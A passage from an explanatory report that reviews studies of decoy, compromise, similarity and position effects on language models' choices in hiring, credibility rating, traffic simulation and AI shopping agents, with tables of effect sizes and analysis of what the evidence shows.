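Phantom decoys also helped the target, though less reliably than ordinary ones. This suggests that the models were not just counting which candidates beat another candidate.

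The last two rows of the table show signs of a compromise effect. A candidate with 1 year of clinical decision-making and 8 years of patient care is no worse overall than the others, but makes the target the middle option. GPT-4 chose the target more often when this candidate was added, and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern less clearly. When the third candidate was instead the most balanced of the three, the target lost much of its share. Ordinary competition could explain part of that loss, since any reasonable new candidate will take some choices from the others.

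### The decoy's gender

The prompts in the first two experiments used "their" for every candidate. In a third experiment, Valkanova and Yordanov used "his" or "her" instead. They gave the target and the competitor opposite genders, varied the decoy's gender and kept all qualifications the same.

With GPT-3.5, the decoy raised the target's share on average only when decoy and target had the same gender. The difference between same-gender and opposite-gender decoys was significant for both male and female targets. In two of the jobs, a male decoy lowered the share of the female target who was better than him. Psychologists call this a repulsion effect. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, by Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, tests several GPT models for this and three other effects of added options.

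Although the prompt told the model to consider only skills and professional experience, a shared pronoun apparently still made the decoy and the target more comparable. Valkanova and Yordanov connect this to Keck and Tang (2020), who found that with human recruiters, male decoys help male candidates more than female ones.

Averaged across the six jobs, gender made no significant difference to how well the decoy worked on GPT-4, but the results varied by job. Gender made no difference in three jobs. In the other three, the decoy worked better when it shared the target's gender and that gender was the usual one for the job, but three jobs are too few to support a rule about stereotypes.

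An audit of a hiring system that compared candidates only in pairs would miss bias caused by decoys. If most applicants for a job are men, more of the men will have a slightly weaker male applicant beside them, so more men will benefit from a decoy. The model could then choose men more often than their qualifications justify, even if it treated a single man and a single woman identically.

### A warning that did not remove the effect

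A decoy can appear without anyone planning it. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that software searching a database for suitable candidates may return some who are worse than others on every requirement. An applicant's old CV may also still be on file, and if the person has since gained experience, it describes a weaker version of the same candidate. Applicants could also create a decoy deliberately by submitting a second, inferior CV.

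To counter the problem, Valkanova and Yordanov added a long warning to the prompt. It defined the ordinary and phantom decoy effects, gave an example with three interpreters, and advised the model to settle the criteria first, compare candidates in pairs, ignore anyone who is worse than another candidate on every qualification, and take time over the decision.

On average, the warning made no significant difference to either model. In GPT-4, it reduced or even reversed the decoy effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, but slightly increased it for the other jobs. Varying the recruiter's description across four versions, from one short sentence to a paragraph about impartiality, made no significant difference either.

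This is weaker evidence against warnings than it may seem. The test compared average effects across six jobs, so it could detect only a large or very consistent change. The model also had to answer with a single letter, so it could not write out the comparisons that the warning recommended. Valkanova and Yordanov showed that a warning did not reliably fix an immediate answer, but they did not test a model that reasons in writing before it answers, which could follow those steps.

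Their task was also much simpler than real recruitment. Each candidate had two qualifications, both easy to rank, whereas a CV contains dozens of details that often can't be compared. The effect often fades in people when options aren't described with neat numbers, but these results don't show whether it also fades in a model that reads full CVs.

### Judging credibility instead of choosing

Search engines and fact-checking tools may use a model to score each item rather than pick one. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) tested whether a misleading online article about COVID-19 seems more credible when shown with a decoy, an article containing more blatant misinformation. Crowdworkers and nine language models rated the target article's credibility, and some of them also saw the decoy.

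Liu and He found decoy effects in both people and models, with the models showing them across more topics and conditions. The larger and more recent models of the time were better at telling credible articles from false ones, but they were also more likely to rate a misleading article higher when a worse one appeared beside it. GPT-4's greater ability did not protect it from the decoy effect in the hiring experiment either.

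Some of the statistically significant differences that Liu and He report are falls in the target's rating, the opposite of what a decoy effect predicts, so a count of significant differences would overstate how often the decoy raised the target's rating. The effect was also weaker when a prompt covered only one search query.

The comparison with hiring is also limited because rating differs from choosing. Shares of choices must add up to 100%, so a gain for the target is a loss for another option, whereas a model can raise or lower all its ratings at once. Regularity and IIA are rules about choice probabilities, so they do not apply to ratings. The relevant principle is simply that an article's credibility does not depend on what appears next to it.

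A higher rating may not change any decision. Suppose a model rates a reliable article 5 out of 5 and a misleading one 2, and a decoy raises the misleading one to 3. A system that shows only the highest-rated article would still show the reliable one, but a system that shows every article rated 3 or higher would now show both.

The explanation may also differ, because a rater who gives the worst article the lowest score may raise the next-worst one to keep the two apart. This can happen without a competitor and with any decoy that is worse than the target. Liu and He's results are good evidence that models score items relative to their neighbours. This tendency is related to the decoy effect in choice but could occur without it.

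### An inferior toll road

A decoy effect also appeared in a traffic simulation whose main purpose was to build a stable model of commuting. In Sun and Li (2025), *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, one language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, represents a group of commuters. On each simulated day, it receives the travel time and toll of every road and names the roads it would use more often. A fixed formula then moves some commuters to those roads, in smaller steps as the days pass.

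In the first setting, a free road takes 45 minutes without traffic, and a toll road takes 30 minutes and costs 30 Hong Kong dollars. Sun and Li then added a second toll road that takes 37 minutes and costs 34 dollars. This road is slower and more expensive than the first toll road but faster than the free one, so it is a decoy for the first. In another setting, they cut the free road's time to 40 minutes and left the rest unchanged.

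| Setting | Free road | First toll road (target) | Second toll road (decoy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free road takes 45 minutes, no decoy | 31% | 69% | – |
| Same, with decoy | 24% | 74% | 2% |
| Free road takes 40 minutes, no decoy | 45% | 55% | – |
| Same, with decoy | 32% | 66% | 1% |

The target gained 5 percentage points in the first setting and 11 in the second, while almost nobody used the decoy. This happened even though the extra traffic slowed the target, by nearly a minute in the first setting according to the simulation's travel-time formula. Congestion normally discourages such a shift, so the decoy's effect on the model's judgement must have been strong enough to outweigh it.

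Sun and Li compared these shares with a standard traffic model that converts time and money into one cost. After they fitted it to the shares from before the decoy was added, it predicted that the decoy would not change them. In another setting, the first toll road had half the capacity. Congestion then made the second toll road slightly faster than the first, so the second was no longer inferior, and it took 49% of the traffic. The language model was evidently responding to the roads' times and tolls rather than favouring the first toll road regardless.

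In its written responses, the model often compared the two toll roads first and noted that one was better on both time and price. It then named that road as worth using again, and considered the free road separately as the slow but cheap alternative. This supports the explanation that a decoy helps its target because the target is clearly better than the decoy in a pairwise comparison. It is not proof, because a model's written reasons do not always reflect what determined its answer.

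Sun and Li wanted to simulate people, so they told the model to reason like a human with limited rationality. The model may have produced a decoy effect partly by imitating how people are thought to behave. A shopping assistant would not normally get such an instruction, so the result is weaker evidence about models in general. The shares also summarize only the six of ten runs closest to the average, which makes the results look steadier than they were.

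### Agents that operate a shop

In the hiring and traffic experiments, the researchers put the options directly into the prompt, but a computer control agent has to find them. It works from an image of the screen or the page's code, plans its next step, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It may never notice the decoy, or may see it only after it has found a suitable option.

Kevin Bösch tested such agents in *Biased decisions of large language models (LLM): Computer control agents and the decoy effect* (2025). This report takes the result from a later paper that Bösch co-wrote, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, in which Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) state that Bösch showed the decoy effect to carry over to these agents. They do not describe the size of the effect, the products or the models. Their description supports the claim that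 a decoy can influence an agent that operates a shop, but does not show how much money or how many purchases that would involve.

### What tests on newer models add

Halimeh and colleagues' own experiment used models that were current in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a simulated grocery shop, 3,600 agents each chose one product from six categories. Some saw a preselected product, and others saw a message about what other people had chosen. Both changed the agents' choices. More reasoning weakened the effect of the preselected product but strengthened that of the message. The experiment did not test dominated options directly, because it included no decoy, but its results make it unsafe to assume that a model which reasons for longer will ignore them.

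In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both of the others, like the candidate with 2 and 2 years in the hiring map. Such candidates barely affected the target's share, but the added portfolio sometimes greatly changed the odds of the model choosing one original portfolio over the other.

The two findings are compatible. If a model's share for one of two portfolios rises from 97% to 99%, the odds triple but the share gains only two points. Buchanan and Foster's IIA index also counts shifts regardless of direction, so shifts towards one portfolio add to shifts towards the other instead of cancelling them out. Their experiment shows that a useless option still changed the choices of models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it did not test the decoy effect.

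The clearest result against a general decoy effect comes from October 2026. Rajput and colleagues registered a prediction before testing Jev, the model that labels customer messages. In one version of the test, they started with a correct and a wrong label, then added a third that was similar to the wrong one. If similar options attract choices to each other, the wrong label should have gained on the correct one.

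When the added label came last in the list, the odds moved by about 10% away from the label it resembled and towards the correct label. In the small Qwen model tested for comparison, they moved in the same direction by about 20%. Researchers call this a similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles.

A near-copy had a larger effect. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the average probability of the correct label fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. Under Luce's model, a perfect copy would have cut it to about 49%. The paraphrase took 12.4%, most of it from the original wrong label, which dropped from 34.4% to 23.6%. This is close to elimination by aspects, a theory in which a chooser discards options that lack some desired feature. Options with the same features are kept or discarded together, so a copy takes part of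 the original's share and leaves the other options' shares unchanged. But under this theory the paraphrase should have got half of the two wrong labels' combined probability, and it got about a third.

The order of the labels complicates the result. When the added label came first, the odds moved towards the correct answer by about 10% if the label resembled that answer, and by about 20% if it resembled the wrong one. Attraction would predict only the first shift. A simpler explanation for both is that Jev separates right from wrong more sharply when the options include a closely related label.

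These findings are consistent with the hiring results, because a label can be similar to another without being dominated by it. A candidate with 2 and 5 years is clearly worse than one with 3 and 6, whereas a paraphrase means the same as the original. In a quarter of the tests, Jev gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original. Together, the studies suggest that a decoy helps its target only if the model can tell that the target is better. An applicant's outdated CV may therefore act as a decoy and help the current one if it is clearly weaker, but it may take some of the current one's share if the two are nearly identical.

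## What an extreme option does to a model's choice

Adding an extreme option, such as a much better and more expensive product, can make a language model more likely to choose the option that is now in the middle. There is less evidence for this compromise effect than for the decoy effect, and the findings conflict. Xie and colleagues found the effect in several GPT models in 2025. In another experiment from that year, models that simulated individual shoppers chose the middle option less often when the list included an extreme one.

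The compromise effect needs its own test because no other option dominates the extreme one. Software that deleted every dominated option from a list before a model saw it would remove all ordinary decoys but leave the extreme options in place.

### When the middle is a sensible choice

An extreme option sometimes gives a model a good reason to change its choice between the target and the competitor, whereas a decoy does not. Suppose a user asks for a beer without mentioning price or quality, and the shop sells the $1.80 beer rated 50 and the $2.60 beer rated 70. The user may care only about price or only about quality. If each step away from the user's ideal beer counts as one unit of loss, either choice could be wrong by one unit. Once the shop adds the $3.40 beer rated 90, the cheapest and most expensive beers could each be wrong by two units, but the middle one by only one. A model that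 minimised the largest possible loss would not favour either of the first two beers, but would choose the $2.60 beer once the third was available. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) similarly attributes people's preference for a middle option to its minimising perceived risk.

This defence works only if the model handles uncertainty in certain ways. If a model had a fixed estimate of how much the user cared about price, it could value each beer separately, and adding a third beer would not change its choice between the first two.

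Researchers can separate caution from bias by stating the user's priorities in the prompt. If adding an extreme option still makes the model choose the middle one more often, uncertainty about those priorities cannot be the reason. GPT-4's compromise pattern in the hiring experiment is hard to explain as caution, because Valkanova and Yordanov had told the model that both qualifications counted equally.

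A buyer's stated priorities affect which product a model chooses. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* offered 12 models pairs of products, one standard and one premium, with a sentence about the purchase. Some sentences encouraged a focus on quality (buying a treat, for example) and others a focus on price (replacing a household item). The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the sentence emphasized quality. When the prompt said only that the user needed the product, the models' choices were much closer to those they made for quality-focused buyers than for price-focused ones. If a third, more expensive product were added, a model with that default might choose it over the middle option. The experiment offered only two products at a time, so it could not show whether this happens.

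A preference for moderate answers is also different from a compromise effect, in which people or models choose an existing option more often after an extreme one is added. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) took moral dilemmas with two possible responses and added a compromise and an alternative that reframed the problem. People and most models chose the compromise most often, and some commercial models chose it about half the time. But the compromise was one of the added options, so this result doesn't show a compromise effect.

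### The middle of the range and the middle of the list

A website that sorts beers by price puts the mid-priced beer in the middle of the list, so a model that picks it may be responding to its price and quality or only to its position. The table compares two imaginary models, each following a fixed rule. Each row covers two of the six possible orders.

| Order of the beers | Always picks the middle slot | Always picks the middle of the range |
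|---|---|---|
| Sorted by price, up or down | $2.60 beer | $2.60 beer |
| $2.60 beer first | $1.80 or $3.40 beer | $2.60 beer |
| $2.60 beer last | $1.80 or $3.40 beer | $2.60 beer |

Both models pick the $2.60 beer when the list is sorted. Over all six orders, the first picks each beer a third of the time, while the second always picks the $2.60 beer. According to *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023), rearranging the options on a screen can also remove or reverse the effects of added options on people's choices.

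Showing every order still leaves a problem, because a list of two has no middle slot. Katsimpokis and colleagues describe a design that avoids this by using two lists of three. Both lists would contain the $1.80 and $2.60 beers. One would add a $1.00 beer rated 30, which puts the $1.80 beer in the middle of the range, and the other would add the $3.40 beer, which puts the $2.60 beer there. Over all six orders, a model that always picked the middle slot would pick each beer equally often in both lists. A compromise effect would shift the odds between the two shared beers towards whichever was in the middle of the range.

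Adding an extreme option can favor the middle option without raising its total share, because some buyers choose the extreme one. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson in which people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-range one. When another group could also choose a high-end camera, about half still chose the mid-range one and the rest split between the other two. If the rest split evenly, the mid-range camera's total share stayed the same, but its share among people who chose one of the original two cameras rose from 50% to 67%.

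### Four effects in GPT models

Xie and colleagues tested several GPT models for four effects of an added option: similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise. They used prompts that elicited choice probabilities and consistently found all four effects, though the pattern differed in some ways from the pattern in humans.

One model can show both attraction, where a similar but inferior option helps its neighbour, and repulsion, where such an option hurts its neighbour. The direction can depend on exactly where the added option lies, as it did when Valkanova and Yordanov moved their third candidate. A model could therefore show all four effects, each for only a few sets of options.

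Xie and colleagues also asked the models for written suggestions and for the pros and cons of each option, because people usually want advice from a chatbot, not a decision. The answers again depended on which options were present. This matters because a model that must name a single product can't recommend one to a thrifty buyer and another to a demanding one, as written advice can, and may pick the middle one for that reason. They did not say which of the four effects appeared in the advice. They published the work as a short abstract without effect sizes or model names, so it is good evidence that GPT models can show a compromise effect, but not that the effect is large or common.

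### People and their digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the decoy and compromise effects on people and on language models imitating them in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each model, or digital twin, received one person's answers to more than 500 survey questions and then answered new questions as that person.

In this part of the study, 501 people and their 501 twins each made three imaginary purchases: one from a pair of products, one from a set with a decoy and one from a set with an extreme option. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, described in text by price and quality.

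| Group | Decoy effect | Compromise effect |
|---|---|---|
| People | Present (0.18, p = 0.01) | Not detected (0.06, p = 0.38) |
| Digital twins | Not detected (−0.24, p = 0.10) | Reversed (−0.54, p < 0.001) |

The first number in each bracket is roughly half the change in the log-odds of choosing the target. The decoy multiplied people's odds of choosing the target by about 1.4, while the extreme option divided the twins' odds by about three.

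Two features of the experiment weaken the twins' result as evidence against a compromise effect. First, the analysis predicted whether each participant chose the target, so it measured the target's total share. The extreme option could have taken many of the target's buyers while still helping it against the competitor, as in the camera example. Second, the twins chose the target far more often than people did, by about 2.9 in log-odds, which is enough to raise a 50% share to 95%. A target that popular can lose many buyers to an attractive new product but can gain few from a decoy.

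Peng and colleagues detected no decoy effect in the twins, even though the prompt told the model to allow for human biases. Sun and Li gave their traffic model a similar instruction and did find a decoy effect, so the instruction alone does not seem to be enough to produce one. Product position may also have affected the twins' choices, because Peng and colleagues describe counterbalancing the order of the three purchases but not the order of the products within each one.

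Human participants who took longer over their choices did show a compromise effect. It became statistically significant at 0.61 standard deviations above the average on a measure based on response time, which would be roughly the slowest quarter of participants. Peng and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it fits the idea that people choose the middle option after weighing a trade-off rather than through carelessness.

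The twins predicted their own human's choice 58% of the time for pairs, 59% when a decoy was added and 55% when an extreme option was added. Random guessing would have scored 50% for pairs and 33% for sets of three. These rates overstate how well the twins predicted individuals, because a twin that always chose a popular target would match every person who also chose it. Across all 19 studies in the project, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20.

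*Do large language models reproduce human context effects in consumer choice?* is a plan for a more direct comparison. The study would measure each effect in people and models on identical choices, then repeat the test as new models appear. The researchers have not yet collected any data.

### Why adding up rankings favours decoys

A chooser could show a decoy effect without a compromise effect if it ranked the options on each attribute and added up the results. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, analyse a rule of this kind. In a set of three, the best option on an attribute gets 3 points, the next gets 2 and the worst gets 1. The chooser multiplies the points by its attention to that attribute, a number between 0 and 1. With two attributes, the probability of choosing option x is:

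p(x) = [w₁ r₁(x) + w₂ r₂(x)] / 2N

Here w₁ and w₂ are the attention weights, r₁(x) and r₂(x) are the option's points, and N is the total points available on one attribute, which is 3 in a pair and 6 in a set of three. If either weight is below 1, the remaining probability is the probability of choosing nothing.

The nursing candidates from the hiring experiment illustrate the rule. The numbers in brackets are years of clinical decision-making and patient care, and both attributes get full attention.

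| Third candidate | Target (3, 6) | Competitor (6, 3) | Third candidate's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | – |
| Decoy (2, 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Extreme (1, 8) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The decoy ranks between the target and the competitor on patient care, where the target is better, so it widens the target's lead there. It ranks last on clinical decision-making, which gives the other two one more point each and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The extreme candidate ranks first on one attribute and last on the other, so it never ranks between the original two and doesn't change the gap between them on either attribute.

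Changing the attention weights cannot make the middle candidate the most popular, because it beats the competitor only when patient care gets more attention than clinical decision-making, and beats the extreme candidate only when patient care gets less. Basu Mallik and colleagues conclude that the rule cannot produce a compromise effect.

They define the effect strictly, however, as the middle option being chosen most often. Under the looser definition, in which the middle option only has to gain share relative to its original rival, the rule can produce a small effect in one direction. Suppose patient care has a weight of 0.4 and clinical decision-making 0.5. The target then gets 48.1% of the choices that go to the original pair. The extreme candidate raises this to 48.6%, and the decoy raises it to 53.7%. But an extreme candidate at the other end, which puts the competitor in the middle,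 lowers the competitor's share from 51.9% to 51.4%. In the design with two lists of three, these results would almost exactly cancel out. A researcher who tested only one end might report a compromise effect that does not occur at the other.

The rule also doesn't fully explain how decoys work. With full attention on both attributes, it gives the decoy 25% of choices, compared with about 2% among the students in 1982. It also lowers the target's total share from 50% to 42%, and no choice of weights can make that share rise in this example. So the rule cannot explain why decoys raised the target's total share among those students and in GPT-4's hiring decisions.

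A more basic objection is that rankings ignore the size of a difference. Under the rule, raising the price of the most expensive beer from $3.40 to $6 would change nothing. But in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, doubling the ratio of the premium product's quality to the standard one's raised the premium product's share by 44 percentage points on average, and doubling the price ratio lowered it by 15. Rank alone can't explain these shifts, because the premium product was always the better and more expensive of the two.

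The argument is still useful for interpreting experiments. A decoy effect without a compromise effect would suggest that a model compares options one attribute at a time and favors an option for beating others. Deleting dominated options would then remove most of the problem. A compromise effect without a decoy effect would suggest that the model ignores dominated options but favors a middle option among the rest, so deleting them would not help.

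Xie and colleagues found both, which counts against simply adding up ranks, but several other processes could explain the result. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that second place could be worth nearly as much as first. If first, second and third place earned 3, 2.5 and 1 points, the middle nursing candidate would have 5 points and the other two 4 each. *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* explains the decoy, compromise and similarity effects in people with a single assumption, that people spend more time comparing options that are more alike. An experiment that records only which option a model chooses may not distinguish these explanations.

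## What the order of options does to a model's choice

Position effects vary greatly in size and direction between language models. On a simulated shopping page, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the top left multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by almost nine. Order has little effect on some other models' choices, while others are more likely to choose an option when it comes last. The findings conflict partly because researchers use "position bias" to mean several different things.

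In a text list, an option has a place in the order, such as first or last. On a web page, it has a horizontal and vertical position, and a model that works from a screenshot receives every product on the screen at once. An option may also have a label, such as the letter A, which a model can favour wherever the option appears. When sellers send offers as messages, the offers can arrive at different times, and a model can accept one before the others have been made.

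*A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, which profiles 29 models, treats choosing an option by its position in a list and accepting the first offer as the same behaviour. The two can look alike in the results but need different explanations. A model that always picks the first of five listed hotels has all five in its prompt, whereas an agent that accepts the first of five offers may not have received the other four yet.

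### Separating the letter from the place

Many tests of order use multiple-choice questions in which option A always comes first, so a model that picks A too often may be favouring either the first position or the letter itself. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which models favoured particular labels, such as B. This can happen because one letter's token can start with a higher score than another's, whatever the options are.

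A researcher can separate the effects of position and label by varying them independently. Suppose a model chooses between products X and Y. Let u be its preference for X over Y in log-odds, p the bonus for coming first and l the bonus for being labelled A. Coming second subtracts p, and being labelled B subtracts l.

| Place of X | Label of X | Log-odds of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | u + p + l |
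| First | B | u + p − l |
| Second | A | u − p + l |
| Second | B | u − p − l |

If the first option is always A, the researcher sees only the top and bottom rows. Half the difference between them is p + l, so the researcher can't tell how much comes from p and how much from l. Half the difference between the two middle rows is p − l, so a researcher who has all four rows can calculate both p and l.

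The two biases can also cancel out. A model with a place bonus of 0.4 and a label bonus of −0.4 would show no bias in the usual test, but on a shopping page without letters, it would choose the first of two equally good products 60% of the time.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) was meant to use the probabilities of the letter tokens to separate the effect of a hotel's position in the list from the effect of its letter label, but none of the models returned usable probabilities, so its results combine the two effects. On average, models recommended the second hotel 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the fifth 3.7 points less often. These small averages are a poor guide to any single model, since most were nearly neutral but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.

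Buchanan and Foster's test with identical portfolios gave similar results when the labels were random, so the bias did not come mainly from a preference for the letter A.

### What newer models do on exam questions

Li and colleagues tested eight models, from a small Qwen3 model to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, on a standard set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They measured each model's accuracy with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, then C, then D. The gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy shows how much the answer's position matters. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the gap again combines the effects of place and label.

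The table gives the gap in percentage points for five of the models. The step-by-step columns show the gap when the model was prompted to reason before answering.

| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate, after five examples | Step by step | Step by step, after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
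| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model showed clearly more position bias than the larger ones, with an average gap of 20.7 points. Among the larger models, the evidence is much weaker for Li and colleagues' conclusion that position bias shrinks as models grow. The 8B model averaged 5.4 points, and DeepSeek-V4, about 200 times its size, averaged 4.6. When the models answered immediately without examples, the 235B model's gap was nearly twice that of the 8B model.

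The evidence that reasoning reduces position effects is better. Without examples in the prompt, thinking step by step reduced the gap in six of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became almost even across positions when Li and colleagues switched on its thinking mode, which produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer.

Examples in the prompt can also create a bias, perhaps because their correct answers are not spread evenly over the letters. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points when it was given five solved questions and answered immediately. The gap also varies with language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and the 32B Qwen3 model's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Li and colleagues used only 1,425 questions for each language other than English, so a gap of a point or two could be chance, but the Chinese and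 Arabic gaps are far too large for that.

The models also had to answer a question using 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Most did best when that document came near the start or end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". In an earlier test, GPT-3.5 scored more than 20 points lower when the document was in the middle. The gap for the newer models averaged about 4 points.

A model can do well on Li and colleagues' test and still choose a product for a user based on the order of the options. An exam question has a correct answer, which a model that reasons well can find in any position, but there is no correct choice between two equally good products.

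### Eight products on a page

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on page layout. They built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. In every trial, they shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and tags such as "sponsored". A shopping agent (a language model that searches for, compares and selects products for a user) then bought one.

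They analysed the purchases with a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in which each product j has a value V(j):

V(j) = row + column + tags + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ ln(reviews) + β₃ (rating) + product constant

The conditional logit turns these values into choice probabilities with the same formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities at a temperature of 1. The product constant captures whatever else makes a product attractive, such as its brand. The researchers assigned places at random, so good products were no more likely than bad ones to appear at the top, and the row and column terms measure the effect of location itself.

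The main analysis covers Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 3,756 to 3,953 choices for each. The table converts the estimates into odds. A figure of 3 for a position means that moving a product there from the bottom right corner triples the model's odds of choosing it over any product that stays put.

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
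| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 2.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, top | 8.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 |

All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. The top left corner was the best position for GPT-4.1 but the worst in the top row for Claude Sonnet 4. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose it about 20% of the time in the middle of the top row, but only about 11% of the time in the top left corner. The exact figure for each cell is less certain than the general pattern, because the analysis assumes that moving up a row has the same effect in every column.

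Dividing the row effect by the model's sensitivity to price puts a price on the move. For Claude Sonnet 4, the row effect was 1.224 and the price effect −1.623, which gives:

exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13

If a product moved to the top row, its seller could therefore slightly more than double its price without losing any of Claude's purchases. The same calculation gives an increase of about 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

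These prices are much higher than the 1% or so that Buecheler and colleagues found for GPT-4o's first slot. The studies used different models and layouts, and they also tested different kinds of choice. Buecheler and colleagues' two products differed only in price, whereas price was one of several considerations in the mock shop. The measured price of a position therefore applies only to the kind of choice tested.

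#### Text lists, newer models and a request to ignore position

The effect also occurs without images. Besbes and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list in a data-exchange format. Products did best in first place with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and in third place with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each product in the list also has a number, from 1 at the top to 8 at the bottom, so this version can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the number.

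The researchers also told the agents to ignore position, but options at the top of the page and the top of the list kept their advantage. When the prompt also said to put price first, the agents became much more sensitive to price, but some position bias remained. Telling the models what to value worked much better than telling them what to disregard, at least for position.

Besbes and colleagues ran a second round of tests on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These newer models were better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but they still showed strong position effects, which varied between companies and between versions of the same company's model. A layout that works for one model may therefore stop working after an update.

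### Opening a product page and buying the product

A low-ranked product can lose sales because an agent never opens its page, or because the agent opens it and then buys something else. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) separated these two stages in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did. They were less likely to open lower-ranked listings, but the drop was smaller than for people. Unlike people, they were least likely to open listings in the middle.

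Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. In every model that had a penalty for middle listings, more effort reduced it, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' results on exam questions.

In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents carried out 20 shopping tasks three times each. In the original layout, they opened the page of one inferior product in 45 of the 60 sessions but never bought it. After the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, the agents opened its page in all 60 sessions and bought it in 48. Attention alone cannot explain this change, because the agents had usually seen the product before the move too. The new slot must also have changed how they treated it.

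The new slot in that test was also marked as sponsored. The mark is unlikely to have helped, since Besbes and colleagues found that a sponsored tag made all three of their models less likely to choose a product. A better explanation is that the agents stopped searching too early. In the failed sessions the researchers reviewed, agents often compared a few visible products and bought one that met the user's basic requirements, even though a better one was further down.

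### Two products in two browser tabs

Showing two products one after the other can produce the opposite bias. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* introduced ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them. Researchers used it to run more than 80,000 trials on 17 models from 2024 and 2025. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the basket. It received the text of each page without images and wrote its reasoning before every action.

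The experiment had three versions. The first used 50 pairs of similar products with their original prices and ratings. The second used pairs with equal ratings, and the third also made their prices equal. The table shows how the chance of choosing a product changed, in percentage points, when the agent viewed it first rather than second. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Chooser | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
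|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4* | −53.6* | −42.7* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3* | −23.5* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −13.6 | −22.1* | −50.5* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5* | −47.4* |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7 | −6.2* | −13.6* |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −2.0 | −19.4* | −34.9* |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8* | 92.0* | 92.7* |
| GPT-5 | 16.7* | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| People | 4.0 | – | – |

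A figure of −50 means the agent picked the second product about 75% of the time. In both matched versions, order had a significant effect on the same 13 of the 17 models. Twelve of them favoured the second product, and GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first, which it chose about 96% of the time whatever the products were.

In the original pairs, only four models showed a significant order effect, and three of those favoured the first product. Differences in rating and price decided most of those choices, so order had little effect. The clearest example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose bias grew from 2 points to 47 as the products became more alike. Buchanan and Foster's portfolios showed the same pattern.

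All the agents wrote down their reasoning, so reasoning alone did not remove the bias. OpenAI trained both o3 and GPT-5 to reason at length, and neither had a significant order effect in the matched pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a reasoning model, did have one. This fits the difference between exam questions and matched products, since more reasoning is of limited use when there is no better option to find.

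#### Are people less biased?

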